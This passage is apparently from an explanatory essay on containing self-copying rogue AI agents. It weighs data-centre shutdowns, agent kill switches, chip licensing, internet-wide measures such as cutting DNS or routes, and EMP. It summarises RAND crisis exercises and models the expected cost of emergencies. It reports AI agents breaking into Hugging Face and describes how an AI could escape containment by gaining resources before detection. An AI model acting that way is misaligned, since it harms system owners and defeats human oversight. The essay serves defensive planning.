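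They give no price for a shutdown, but it need not be very high. If a data centre has 200 other customers and each loses $50,000 a day (both figures are invented), a shutdown costs $10 million a day. Three days would cost $30 million, which is less than the normal yearly bill in the example. The difficulty is shutting the data centre down in time.

Some companies are building more targeted ways to stop agents. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can stop a single agent or a whole company account and block the credentials the agent needs, but it works only for agents that a customer has connected to it. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed that advanced chips should run only with a valid licence. This could work on hijacked hardware, but only if countries agreed to build the licensing system into new chips and attackers couldn't disable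 it.

Somebody also has to decide when to use such powers. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

### Shutting down the internet and other last resorts

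*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines measures the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice against an agent that has already spread around the world. Vermeer assumes the agent is so dangerous that governments would accept enormous damage to stop it.

One option is to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. It relies on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of which are based in the United States. If all the root servers stopped, most lookups would keep working for about a day, because other computers keep temporary copies of the records, and would then fail. People would struggle to reach websites, but an agent could use the numerical addresses, so the measure could easily harm the defenders more than the agent.

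Another option is to make the largest network operators withdraw the routes that tell traffic where to go. That would make most of the internet unreachable, but many of those operators are outside the United States. Physically disconnecting the internet is even harder because there are more than 1,500 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

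None of these measures would delete any agents. Defenders would still have to clean every machine, and they would have to coordinate the work without the internet.

Vermeer doesn't estimate the cost in money. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, or about $82 billion a day. If a shutdown stopped a quarter of that output, which is a guess, a week would cost about $144 billion in the United States alone. That is about 2,000 times the cost of shutting down the data centre in the earlier example for a week. The estimate leaves out deaths from failed emergency services and any lasting damage.

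An electromagnetic pulse would be far worse. A nuclear weapon detonated high above the atmosphere creates a burst of energy that can destroy electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the continental United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. A metal-sided building without windows cuts the strength of the pulse to a tenth, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for the start of a war. Vermeer thinks the conditions for using a pulse successfully are extremely unlikely to all be met.

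He considers AI tools more promising, though speculative. One kind, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto machines and use up the computing power that the rogue agent needs, leaving less for the machines' owners too. Another kind, a hunter program, would find and delete the agent. Both would have to break into other people's computers, and a hunter with enough freedom to beat a capable rogue agent might be hard to control.

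Remote deletion did not get rid of Emotet or Mozi for good, partly because deleting malware doesn't fix the weakness that let it in. A hunter program that also patched the weakness might do better, but it could break the systems it was meant to protect.

Vermeer concludes that prevention is essential because there are no reliable tools for a global emergency. His argument is persuasive for the extreme case he chose, but it applies less to an agent that has reached a few hundred servers, because he deliberately left out local measures such as dividing networks and cutting power to particular data centres.

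### What officials lacked in crisis exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran in 2025 to test how people might make these decisions. Groups of current and former officials and policy analysts played the US president's senior security advisers. They were told that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading worldwide.

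If China had launched the attack, the players wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, but if a rogue agent had, they would need China's help to contain it. In July 2026, it took nine days to establish that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, even though both companies were willing to investigate. A government facing a much larger attack might have to choose between these incompatible responses before it knew who was responsible.

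Players also thought the government was poor at shutting down particular systems without shutting down everything. They asked how emergency measures would affect the economy and society, and thought the answer would require more analysis. This lack of preparation could raise the cost of suppression, because officials who can't switch off only the infected systems may feel forced to switch off far more healthy ones too.

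The exercises aren't evidence of how likely such a crisis is, because RAND wrote the scenario. But they did show that some spending would be useful whoever the attacker was, such as spending on backup systems for critical infrastructure and plans for isolating data centres.

### Adding a small chance of an emergency

An emergency that costs *E* and has a yearly chance *p* of happening adds *pE* to the average yearly bill. If a week without the internet costs the estimated $144 billion, a one-in-10,000 chance of such a week each year adds $14.4 million to the normal bill of $36 million.

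The effect on prevention can be much larger. In the example, halving arrivals permanently saved $8 million a year and was worth $160 million upfront at a 5% discount rate. If it also halved the chance of the emergency, it would be worth

(8 million + *pE*/2) / 0.05

dollars, which gives:

| Yearly chance of the emergency | Added to the yearly bill | Upfront value of halving arrivals |
|---|---|---|
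| None | $0 | $160m |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1.4m | $174m |
| 1 in 10,000 | $14.4m | $304m |
| 1 in 1,000 | $144m | $1.6bn |
| 1 in 100 | $1.44bn | $14.6bn |

The emergency hardly affects the value of prevention if its probability is one in 100,000. At one in 1,000, it accounts for nine tenths of that value, far more than ordinary scams and break-ins.

Halving arrivals might not halve the chance of an emergency, however. In the capacity model, it raises the tipping point only from 100 agents to 125, so a large outbreak would still exceed it. Slower copying or spare enforcement capacity would do more. Suppose defenders spent $7.5 million a year on enough standby staff to double *K* from 300 to 600. The reserve would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of the emergency by about 1 in 19,000, even if it had no other benefit. A small chance of disaster is therefore a reason for better suppression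 as well as for prevention.

Nobody knows which row of the table is right. A record without emergencies is little help, because rare events can go a long time without happening. Twenty years without an emergency would rule out only yearly chances above about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a yearly chance of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 such years in which agents and defences stayed the same, but AI agents change every few months.

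It may be easier to work out how likely an emergency would have to be to change a decision. A programme that permanently halves arrivals for $300 million is a bad investment in the original example with monthly removal. If it also halves the chance of a $144 billion emergency, it breaks even when that chance is about one in 10,000 a year. Careful people could put the chance well above or below that, and no evidence available in December 2026 would settle the disagreement.
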